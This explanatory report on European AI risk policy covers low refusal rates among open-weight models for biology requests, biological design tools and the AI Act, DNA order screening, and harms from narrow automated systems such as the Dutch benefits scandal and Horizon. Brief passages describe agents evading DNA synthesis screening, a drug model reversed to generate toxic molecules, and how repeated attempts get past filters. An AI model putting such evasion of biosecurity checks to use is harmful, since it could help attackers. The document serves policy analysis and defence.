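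Many open-weight models refuse few high-risk biology requests, even before anyone removes their safeguards. When Reflection put 398 such requests to its 13 models, ten refused fewer than 36% of them. Beam refused about 65%, and the highest refusal rate was 77%.

Reflection judged Beam safe to release partly because comparable models were already available. That reasoning could lead to the slippery slope that critics of marginal risk have described, and European regulators cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

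### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, mainly to improve defences against disease. It will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, according to a government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. This approach is useful however much chatbots help attackers, because earlier detection helps whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate.

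The government has promised the lab £100 million. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that a further £65 million will pay for disease surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed up to £100 million, mostly in credits for their own models. The companies set the prices of those models, so the credits probably cost them much less than their stated value. Google DeepMind will also work with the lab on research.

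The lab will be an independent nonprofit, but it will rely on companies whose products may add to the danger it is meant to counter. This conflict of interest would be more serious if the lab also had to judge whether those companies' models were safe. Britain has left that work to the AI Security Institute, which received another £120 million in the same announcement, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026).

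## What do specialised biology models add to the risk?

Biological design tools are AI models, trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences, that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. Scientists have used them to design working proteins and viruses that infect only bacteria. But Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, found no published study in which AI designed a new germ that infects people and a laboratory then showed that it worked.

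### What the tools take in and give out

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, learned how chain, shape and function are related. A user describes part of a protein, such as a fragment of the chain or keywords for its function, and ESM3 fills in the rest (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*). It returns a complete chain or a three-dimensional structure.

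In one experiment, ESM3 designed a glowing protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative. Chan and colleagues report an estimate that natural evolution would take hundreds of millions of years to produce that much change. Other tools generate DNA. Evo 2, for example, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA and can produce stretches around a million letters long.

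Specialised biology models are generative, but one of them, ESM3, cannot draft a letter or explain why an experiment failed. Within its field it is still much more flexible than a spam filter, since it can help one scientist look for a medicine and another improve an industrial enzyme. European law has trouble classifying it because it has more uses than a single-task tool but fewer than a general-purpose model.

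### Novices with old methods, experts with new ones

The main fear about chatbots is that they will help people with little training follow methods that specialists already know, which could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. Design tools could instead help a trained scientist make something new, such as a germ that existing vaccines do not stop, which could increase the damage from a single attack.

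Nature already supplies dangerous germs, and anyone skilled enough to use a design tool could choose one of those over an untested design that might not work. This is a strong reason to doubt that design tools add much to the risk from a lone attacker, who would probably prefer something known to work. It is a weaker reason in the case of a government programme with years to experiment. Chan and colleagues expect such programmes to gain less from AI relative to what they can already do, but a small improvement could matter more because they have the staff and laboratories to exploit it.

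The evidence does not yet show how much specialised biology models add to the risk. Most studies of design tools show what the tools can produce, but do not compare what people achieve with and without them. The trials with novices made that comparison for chatbots.

### What scientists have made with them

The best-known early warning came from chemistry. In 2022 researchers took a drug-discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules and reversed its goal. Within hours it had generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some known and some new. These were predictions, and someone would still have had to find out which molecules could be made and whether they were as toxic as predicted. But the demonstration showed that a model that is good at screening out toxic molecules can be equally good at finding them, because both tasks use the same knowledge.

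Biologists have since used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria and that doctors may be able to use against infections. In laboratory tests, 16 of the phages were viable, and these differed substantially from known ones. Writing a whole genome was a larger step than designing a protein, because all the parts of a virus have to work together.

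The experiment was still a long way from producing a human disease. The researchers started from the genome of a small natural phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Another group found that the viable phages Evo 2 generated stayed within a narrow range of known relatives, and others found that the model's longer sequences often lack the large-scale organisation of natural DNA. A virus dangerous to people would also have to multiply in human cells, spread from person to person and cause serious illness, none of which can be tested in an experiment on bacteria.

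Evo 2's developers tried to limit the danger by leaving viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later trained the model on such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to predict which variants of the Covid-19 virus would evade immunity. When anyone can download a model, excluding data from its training can delay specialists but does not reliably stop them.

### How many tools could be dangerous?

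According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* identified 1,107 tools from 76 countries. Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The analysts examined 57 of the most advanced in detail.

Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the highest-performing tools (13 of 57) had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those (eight of 13) were fully open source. Reclassifying one of the 13 as open or closed would change the second figure by almost eight percentage points. The first figure is also a poor guide to the other thousand or so tools, because the analysts picked the 57 for their advanced capabilities.

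The survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain. This suggests that developers were not systematically restricting access to the riskier tools, which is more worrying than the exact share of tools that are open.

Bengio and colleagues also report that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools, or about 11, had any safeguard. Many of the others may do nothing an attacker would want, and a safeguard on a harmless tool achieves little, so the share of high-risk tools with safeguards would be a better measure.

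### What a computer design still needs

A design is only a computer file. Someone has to turn it into DNA, get the DNA to work in a living system, measure the result, and usually revise the design and try again. An attacker would also have to produce the weapon in quantity and release it effectively. Some of the most important properties would be especially hard to check. For instance, a model might predict that a new virus would spread between people, but an attacker could not confirm this without infecting people, which would risk exposing the plot.

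AI agents could make the computational work easier for non-specialists. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on choosing and running biology tools. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a particular function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could operate ESM3 and a second tool, though most did not do so consistently. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help, so even a knowledgeable user would struggle to predict what an agent needed to be told.

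Agents have done better on a set of tests called ABC-Bench. Chan and colleagues report that every agent they tested beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory equipment. In three laboratory checks, a robot following instructions written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly. BioMARS, which combines AI agents with a two-armed robot, grew cells about as well as people do by hand. Many of the novices in Active Site's trial failed to grow cells, so robots might eventually reduce the need for practical skill.

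In the largest demonstration, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. GPT-5 proposed experiments, robots carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. After more than 36,000 experiments, the system had cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. Each experiment was a small reaction with a different mixture of ingredients, and the robots could quickly measure how well it worked. Developing a virus would involve slower steps and results that are harder to interpret.

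Someone who uses a commercial automated laboratory needs less skill, but has to send the work to a company that can ask about its purpose and could refuse a suspicious project or call the police. That protection disappears if the user owns the laboratory robot, although buying one also leaves a record.

### Does the AI Act cover ESM3?

Qureshi and colleagues argue that the AI Act's duty to assess the risk of biological weapons should apply to ESM3, but conclude that it does not currently seem to. The main obstacle is that the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk only if it counts as general-purpose.

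There is a reasonable argument that ESM3 qualifies as general under the Act. One of the Act's recitals treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from large amounts of data without human labels. The smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. ESM3 can predict a protein's shape, suggest its function or design a new protein, and other software can build on the results. The Act's criteria for designating models below its computing threshold also mention biological sequences as a type of input and output.

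But the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that ESM3 is not one. Under the guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Commission argues that language allows a model to communicate, store knowledge and reason across an unusually wide range of tasks. The guidelines exclude models trained specifically for chess, weather or physical systems, and ESM3 is more like these than like a chatbot. The mention of biological sequences applies only to models that are already general-purpose, so it could refer to a chatbot that also reads DNA.

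Qureshi and colleagues say that even the smallest version of ESM3 passes the guidelines' computing test, with about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. This looks like a mistake. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of data, so 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report give about 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, well below the test's threshold. Their figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. The legal case is therefore weakest for the smallest version, which is also the hardest to control because anyone can download it. People can use the largest version only through the company's own interface, which filters for safety.

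The largest version of ESM3 was trained with about a tenth of the computing power at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so the Commission would need evidence of the model's capabilities to designate it. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They acknowledge that this is a subjective assessment based on the model's documentation, and they did not measure what anyone could do with the model. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much risk in practice.

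The narrow reading seems to describe the current rules better, but it makes for odd policy, because whether a model can write sentences is a poor guide to whether it can help design a dangerous protein. Without new legislation, the Commission could revise its guidelines to count a model as general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks within one field. That would be quick but might cover many harmless scientific models. An amendment allowing the Commission to designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose would be more precise but would take much longer.

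Export controls are another option. EU rules on goods with both civilian and military uses cover some biotechnology but do not list biological AI models. Adding the models could limit their spread abroad, but would do little to stop someone already in the EU from misusing them.

### Checking orders for DNA

Someone has to make the DNA for a design, whatever software produced it. Laboratories commonly order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. A company can do this without knowing whether a chatbot, a design tool or a textbook helped the customer. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into physical material.

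AI makes screening that relies on comparing sequences easier to evade. ESM3's glowing protein kept its function although much of its sequence had changed. A harmful protein could likewise differ so much from its known relatives that a search for similar sequences misses it. Agents also beat the median expert on ABC-Bench's tests of evading such screening. Defenders can use models that predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, but that is harder than finding a match and could produce more false alarms. Checking that the customer has a genuine laboratory and a good reason for the order also helps, because it does not depend on recognising the sequence.

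Benchtop machines that make DNA create another gap. Their owners do not have to send each sequence to a supplier, so any check has to happen in the machine itself.

### The proposed European Biotech Act

EU countries have different rules on screening, and some have none. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), a proposal mainly meant to make Europe's biotechnology industry more competitive, would introduce common rules for products that could be especially dangerous if misused.

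Sellers of listed products would have to verify each customer's identity and affiliation, ask about the intended use and decide whether the customer has a legitimate need. They could reuse a check made in the previous five years if the new order was not significantly different. They would have to keep records for three years, refuse suspicious orders and report them to a national contact point within 24 hours. A home delivery address, for example, could be grounds for suspicion. Benchtop machines would need a built-in way to screen for dangerous sequences. National inspectors could make test purchases, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide turnover.

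These customer checks depend on a list of products and sequences. If a seller does not recognise that an AI-designed sequence belongs on the list, the order may never trigger the duty to check the buyer. The Commission could update the list as the science changes, but companies would still need screening methods that detect new versions of known dangerous sequences.

The proposal also partly addresses the gap that Qureshi and colleagues describe. A group of up to 25 independent experts would monitor biological AI models and could formally alert the Commission and member states to a dangerous model that falls outside the AI Act. The Commission and member states would then have to take "appropriate measures", but the proposal does not directly require the developer to test the model or restrict access to it.

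None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's committees for public health and industry lead the work there, according to EU Reporter. The numbering of the Parliament's *Amendments 603-857* indicates that members proposed more than 850 changes to the draft report. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reported in mid-2026 that full negotiations between the EU institutions had not begun. National Law Review's *Council of the EU Agrees on Mandate on Measures to Advance Biotechnology* (2026) explains that the position the member states agreed on 16 June concerned a companion directive on genetically modified microorganisms and organ processing, not the regulation that contains the DNA rules.

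The regulation was still a proposal on 7 October, when a committee of Austria's upper house debated it. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that all the parties there broadly supported its aims, but that Austria's federal states had objected to giving the Commission more and more powers.

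## What harm have narrower automated systems done in Europe?

Narrow automation has already done serious harm in Europe, as courts and official inquiries have documented, while nobody has yet used AI to carry out a biological attack. The Dutch government has recognised more than 43,000 parents as victims of its childcare benefits scandal. British courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on accounting software with no AI in it. Faulty software caused only part of this harm, and much of it came from strict laws, officials who trusted the output and institutions that ignored complaints for years. Narrow systems also prevent harm, most clearly in cars, so their overall effect can't be judged from scandals alone.

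### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose 1,000,000 people claim a benefit and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, cheat. A model that catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 4,500 cheats and 49,750 honest people. Only about 8% of the people it flags have cheated, because honest claimants so outnumber cheats that even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

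The maker could truthfully say that the model classifies 95% of claimants correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would classify 99.5% correctly. The maker would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45% for half of the flagged people to be guilty.

Such a model can still help officials choose which files to review. An official who checks files at random finds one cheat in every 200, compared with one in 12 from the model's list. A place on the list justifies rechecking a file, but it is far too weak a reason to stop someone's payments, because 11 of every 12 people listed have not cheated.

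The result depends on how well officials check the list. If they confirm 90% of the cheats and accuse 5% of the honest people on it, about 62% of those they accuse are guilty. If they trust the computer and accuse half of the honest people, the share falls to 14%, and almost 25,000 honest people face a penalty.

Real systems often look for any incorrect payment, which is more common than fraud, so more of their flags are right. After a pilot, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions expected that 64% of the housing benefit claims its model rated high-risk would be wrong. The real share was between 34% and 37% in each of three years, according to figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained in 2024. Officials had therefore checked about 200,000 people whose claims were correct.

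### What the Dutch risk model scored

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, based on what they expect to earn and how much care they expect to use. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office, part of the tax administration, used a machine-learning model to choose which new or changed applications staff should check by hand. It also used the model for rent benefit.

The junior finance minister explained the model to parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Staff trained it on thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. Each month it compared the new applications with those examples, using indicators such as income, number of children, debts to the benefits office and the distance between home and nursery. It gave every application a score between 0 and 1. The average score was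 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. They saw neither the score nor the reason for it. They therefore could not be swayed by how high a score was, but they also could not go straight to the likely mistake or tell the parent what had caused the check.

New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. People already receiving the benefit kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase. The office could wrongly cut the benefit if parents did not send the documents that officials asked for, or if it failed to record them properly.

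The office had meant the checks to catch errors early and spare parents large repayments later. The ministry accepts that the checks often led to large repayments because the law was so strict. For years, officials and courts held that parents could lose the whole year's benefit if they could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A parent who had received €10,000 and lacked proof of a €200 payment could owe the full €10,000.

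One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory in its 2020 investigation, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The office had already dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

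Removing nationality from the model did not necessarily make it fair. The ministry found that single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes under €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 childcare applications with the highest scores. It attributed part of this to the benefit paying the most to people with low incomes, but could not rule out bias.

The training method could have made any bias worse, because the office kept adding applications that the model had selected to the training data. If officials mostly check poor single parents, they will mostly find mistakes by poor single parents, and the next version of the model will learn from those. The office also added some randomly chosen applications, which should have limited the effect.

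### What Dutch officials did without the model

The scandal began years before the model was used, and officials did some of the worst damage themselves. When they suspected organised fraud, they often investigated a childcare agency and treated all its customers as suspects. In 2014, for example, they stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. The national ombudsman concluded in 2017 that this approach was disproportionately harsh.

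Staff also searched for people by nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found a 2013 request for a monthly list of every applicant's nationality, meant to reveal unusual activity in particular groups. In two fraud investigations, staff obtained the details of all applicants with a certain nationality. Staff chose to run these ordinary database searches, and the authority found them discriminatory as well.

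The tax administration made this harder to discover. It told the authority in July 2017 that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that the administration's statements had been incorrect or incomplete. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry described the treatment of parents as an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the misuse of nationality data.

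By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had asked for compensation and the Dutch government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The recognised victims had received about €40,400 on average. About 14,740 of them, or a third, had failed a quick first assessment and were recognised only after a fuller one, in which they could tell their story. *Motie van het lid Mathlouti* (Mathlouti, 2026), a motion in the Dutch parliament, puts the number of affected children at about 120,000.

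The number of victims is now in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. Some had qualified partly because the government could not show that it had written to them before stopping their benefit, and postal records have since turned up. The junior minister responsible, Sandra Palmen, rejects NRC's conclusion in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). She argues that the records show that the office sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. She has refused to reassess anyone, saying that doing so would cause great distress.

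Her argument is a good reason not to accept NRC's figure, but it also means nobody can verify the official one. Neither figure measures the harm done by the risk model, because the government did not record which victims the model had selected.

### The SyRI judgment

A court ruled against another Dutch system, SyRI, without requiring proof that it had cost a particular person money. The social affairs ministry devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it to list people they suspected of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). It combined records from different public bodies on matters such as work, tax, housing and debt, and picked out people who matched a risk profile.

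The Hague District Court ruled on 5 February 2020 that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court accepted that the state may use new technology against benefit fraud. But the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the court could not check whether such a large intrusion was justified. People the system flagged could not check either, and the law did not require the authorities to tell them they had been flagged.

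*Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, a summary by the civil liberties group Liberties, stresses the danger of discrimination, because authorities used the system, SyRI, in what they called problem neighbourhoods. The judges identified a risk of discrimination but did not find that it had occurred. The American Society of International Law reports that Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, had warned the judges that SyRI posed a particular threat to the poorest.

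The government argued that publishing the model would help people cheat. This is a reasonable concern about exact thresholds, which a claimant could try to stay below, but a much weaker reason to hide the model from judges or an independent inspector.

Dutch regulators are still trying to find out which other tools have similar faults. *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026), a February letter from the data protection authority, assesses the tax administration's plan for testing its selection tools. The authority had urgently asked for that plan by December 2025, almost six years after the SyRI judgment.

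### Welfare scores in France and Sweden

France's family benefits fund, CNAF, has used an algorithm since about 2010 to score households and decide which to investigate. The scored households include about 32 million people, almost half the population. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code of two older versions of the algorithm and published its analysis in November 2023. Having a low income, being unemployed and receiving the minimum-income benefit each raised a household's score. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the system.

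The fund defends the model by saying it is meant to find overpayments, whether or not they are deliberate. Mistakes are probably more common among people whose benefits change with every short-term job, so an accurate model could easily give them higher scores. But this means they face more inspections partly because the state has given them more complicated rules to follow.

Swedish evidence comes closer to measuring errors. The investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet examined just over 6,000 applications for a benefit paid to parents who stay at home with a sick child. The social insurance agency had investigated all of these applications in 2017. It had picked some at random and the rest with a machine-learning model, so the journalists could compare the model's choices with the random sample.

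They reported in November 2024 that the model was more likely to wrongly flag women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. The agency replied that its system was lawful and that anyone entitled to the money still received it. That limits the harm, although innocent parents still have to go through an investigation. The data were seven years old by then, so they may not describe later versions of the model.

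Simple rules can cause the same harm as machine learning. The Dutch student finance agency used a short risk profile, based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, to decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to have moved out. Students with a migration background faced far more checks than others, although the profile did not include origin. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

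### Horizon and the British Post Office

Horizon is an accounting system made by Fujitsu, and it did not score or predict anything. The British Post Office began installing it in its branches in 1999. Self-employed postmasters ran most of these branches, and their contracts made them responsible for losses.

In the first volume of its report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the installation began that bugs in Horizon could show losses that had not occurred. A 2019 High Court judgment describes one such bug. A postmaster recorded an £8,000 cash transfer to another branch, the screen froze, and each further press of Enter recorded the transfer again. The software counted £32,000 in transfers and wrongly showed £24,000 as missing.

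To start the next accounting period, the postmaster then had to pay the difference, accept it as a debt or enter figures that made the accounts balance. If she changed the figures, prosecutors could charge her with false accounting as well as theft. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, has little doubt that lawyers advised many clients to admit false accounting, because a conviction for theft would probably mean prison. Those guilty pleas must have made the software's figures look correct.

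Since 2000, English courts have also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. A postmaster saw only her own branch's accounts, while Fujitsu held the records of known errors. Many postmasters recall Post Office helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. One bug could therefore affect many branches while each postmaster thought it affected only hers.

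Postmasters complained almost as soon as the system arrived. Senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that it could make such errors, but the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", in the words of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. Only a lawsuit by about 555 people, which ended in 2019, established the truth.

Williams estimates that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 people, possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted, often after losing their business and reputation. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025. Families attribute 13 suicides to the scandal. Williams lacked the medical evidence to confirm the cause of each death but considers the link a real possibility. He also accepts that some shortfalls were genuine and came from mistakes in the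 branches.

By 31 January 2026, the Post Office compensation schemes had paid about £1.44 billion, but 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026). A special 2024 law had overturned 611 convictions. Police have identified 53 people of interest and questioned 13 of them under caution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. The police hope to send files to prosecutors in early 2028, if they get enough money to double their team.

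### The flash crash of 2 May 2022

Trading software can do damage much faster. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created an order worth $444 billion.

In May 2024, two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, published their findings on a Citigroup sell order. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the $444 billion order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that splits a large order into small sales over the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe in about 15 minutes before the trader noticed and cancelled the order. Sweden's main share index fell by about 8% within minutes, then recovered most of the loss.

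The algorithm worked as designed, and the bank's software displayed a warning pop-up to the trader. But the pop-up contained 711 warnings and showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling down. People who see harmless warnings every day learn to click past them, so too many false alarms can make a warning system almost useless.

The regulators therefore blamed the bank as well as the trader. Citigroup had no hard limit that would have rejected the whole order, and the staff who monitored trading in real time were slow to act on alerts. The two regulators fined it almost £62 million, and Germany's regulator added about €13 million. Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, let the trades stand, including those of investors whose own automatic orders had sold their shares near the lowest price.

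### Driver assistance and automated cars

Cars provide the best evidence that narrow automation can save lives. Almost 20,000 people died on the EU's roads in 2024. Since July of that year, every new car sold in the EU has needed automatic emergency braking and a system that steers the car back if it drifts out of its lane. The European Commission expects these and the other newly required safety features to save more than 25,000 lives by 2038.

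Studies of real crashes support that forecast. Fildes, Keall and colleagues (2015) combined data from several European countries and Australia and found 38% fewer rear-end crashes among cars with low-speed emergency braking. Sternlund, Strandroth and colleagues (2017) studied lane-departure systems in Volvos in Sweden. On faster roads without ice or snow, the systems cut head-on and single-car crashes with injuries by an estimated 53%, although the true reduction could have been as low as 11%. Careful drivers may be more likely to buy cars with such equipment, so the researchers compared crashes the system could prevent with crashes it could not.

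An automatic emergency brake has the same problem with false alarms as a fraud detector, because almost every second of driving is harmless. A car that braked at every faint sign of danger would cause crashes behind it. Manufacturers therefore program the system to wait until a collision is very likely, so it sometimes brakes too late to avoid one.

Systems that steer and control speed for long periods are more troubling, because the driver remains responsible but has little to do except watch. The Dutch Safety Board, an official accident investigator, warned in 2019 that this makes drivers less alert, and that manufacturers and regulators had paid too little attention to the new risk. In the United States, the federal road safety agency studied hundreds of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot and reported in 2024 that drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently contributed to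 at least 13 fatal ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, has found little evidence that such systems prevent crashes, as emergency braking does.

Europe has no comparable public count, partly because police reports rarely show whether an assistance system was switched on. American drivers and roads are different, so we cannot infer from the US figures how many Europeans have died this way. But European drivers probably also have difficulty staying alert while a machine does the work.

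It will take even longer to judge cars that drive without supervision. Suppose human drivers cause one death every 200 million kilometres. An automated fleet would have to drive about 600 million kilometres without a death before we could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe. Europe's few automated cars have driven far less than that. Researchers can learn sooner from minor crashes, which are much more common, but a car that avoids those may not avoid fatal ones.

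### Would people have done better?

Officials can also do serious harm without automated systems. In Britain's Windrush scandal, the Home Office detained or deported people who had lived legally in the country since childhood, because they could not produce documents for every year of residence. No algorithm selected these people, but officials applied a harsh rule and treated missing paperwork as proof against them, as Dutch officials did in the benefits scandal.

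Software changes the scale of the harm because a bug or a badly chosen indicator affects every case it touches in the same way. A prejudiced official can harm only the people whose files they handle, and a colleague might decide differently. The consistency of software can also make an error easier to prove and correct, because investigators can rerun the program and find everyone affected. The Swedish journalists could measure unfairness because the agency had kept data on its selections. But outsiders need access to such records, and the case of Fujitsu's error records shows that access is far from guaranteed.

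It is unclear whether people trust computers more than they trust other people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands with more than 2,800 participants, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants judged cases with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they followed the algorithm no more often than the expert. In one experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whoever gave it. The civil servants did not do this, but they took part soon after the benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful.

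The experiments lasted minutes, and nobody's job depended on the answer. The Post Office, by contrast, had strong motives to trust Horizon besides any general faith in machines. If the software was unreliable, the Post Office's prosecutions were unsafe and it owed thousands of people money. Telling staff to think critically about a computer's output would not have removed those motives.

An appeal can correct such errors only if the person who hears it can see how the system reached its result and has no stake in defending it. The AI Act's human oversight requirements might help with scoring systems, but lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the older data protection law by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company therefore cannot avoid the rules by having an employee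 approve every result the computer produces.

In February 2025 the court considered the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. A company cannot automatically withhold the explanation by citing trade secrets, because a court or regulator can examine them and decide what the customer may see. Such an explanation could help a Dutch parent with a high risk score. The same right probably would not have helped a postmaster, because Horizon did not assess her and only showed money as missing.

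## How do the risks of generative systems differ from those of narrower automation?

The Dutch benefits office and the British Post Office did much of their damage by reaching wrong conclusions about honest people. General-purpose generative models also make mistakes, but many of the fears about them concern models that work well for users who mean harm. This difference affects who suffers, what a test can prove and what regulators can do afterwards. The contrast holds for typical systems but not for some important ones, including social media ranking systems and AI agents.

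### Seven points of comparison

| | Narrow automation | General-purpose generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cause of the worst harm | Errors by the system and the people who run it | Users who intend harm |
| Who suffers | People the system assesses or serves | Often strangers who never used the system |
| Uses to foresee | One or a few | As many as users can think of |
| Whether tests can cover them | Largely, with random samples of real cases | Only partly, because attackers look for gaps |
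| How harm comes to light | Slowly, through complaints and appeals, but with records to check | Often quickly, but with little sign of which model helped |
| Whether anyone can withdraw it | The operator can switch it off | The company can close a hosted model, but nobody can recall downloaded copies |
| Pattern of losses | Mostly frequent and moderate | From frequent frauds to rare attacks that could be extreme |

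People affected by a narrow system have usually dealt with the organisation behind it. They claimed a benefit, ran a post office or bought a car, so the organisation could contact them if it found an error. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice has probably never dealt with the company that made the voice tool, and the company has no record of her.

The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that a provider did not intend but that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A program that scores benefit claims has few foreseeable misuses. An official might treat a high score as proof of fraud, or apply the program to a benefit it was not trained on. Nobody could list all the foreseeable misuses of a model that answers questions about chemistry, law and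 computer code.

Tests are also better at measuring errors than misuse. An office that rechecks 2,000 random decisions and finds 20 mistakes can conclude that its true error rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%. Attackers look for requests that testers missed and repeat whatever works, so their requests are not a random sample. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

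In February 2026 David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him and gives an example from the same month. After extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

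Errors in narrow systems can take years to uncover, even when good records exist. Fujitsu had records of Horizon's bugs, but it was about 20 years before a court established that the software was unreliable. A hospital notices much sooner that someone has locked its files, but it cannot tell from the malware which model, if any, helped to write it. Providers of high-risk systems and of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents once they can establish a causal link to their product. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that establishing that link is hard with agents, because the model, its tools and the customer's settings may all have contributed.

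The AI Act's rules on withdrawal also differ. After a serious incident, national authorities must take measures, such as a recall, against a high-risk system, whereas the Commission can decide whether to act against a general-purpose model.

### Two expressions for expected harm

Analysts can estimate the harm that a system's errors do in a year by multiplying three terms:

*harm from errors = cases decided × error rate × harm per error*

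"Cases decided" is the number of decisions in a year, "error rate" is the share of them that are wrong, and "harm per error" is the average loss from each wrong decision.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benefits office decides 500,000 claims a year. Its software gets 1% of them wrong, and each mistake costs a claimant €800. The 5,000 mistakes cost claimants €4 million a year.

The expression for deliberate harm uses the four quantities in the method of Murray and colleagues:

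*harm from misuse = willing actors × attempts × chance of success × harm per success*

Here "willing actors" are the people or groups prepared to attack, and "attempts" is the yearly number for each of them.

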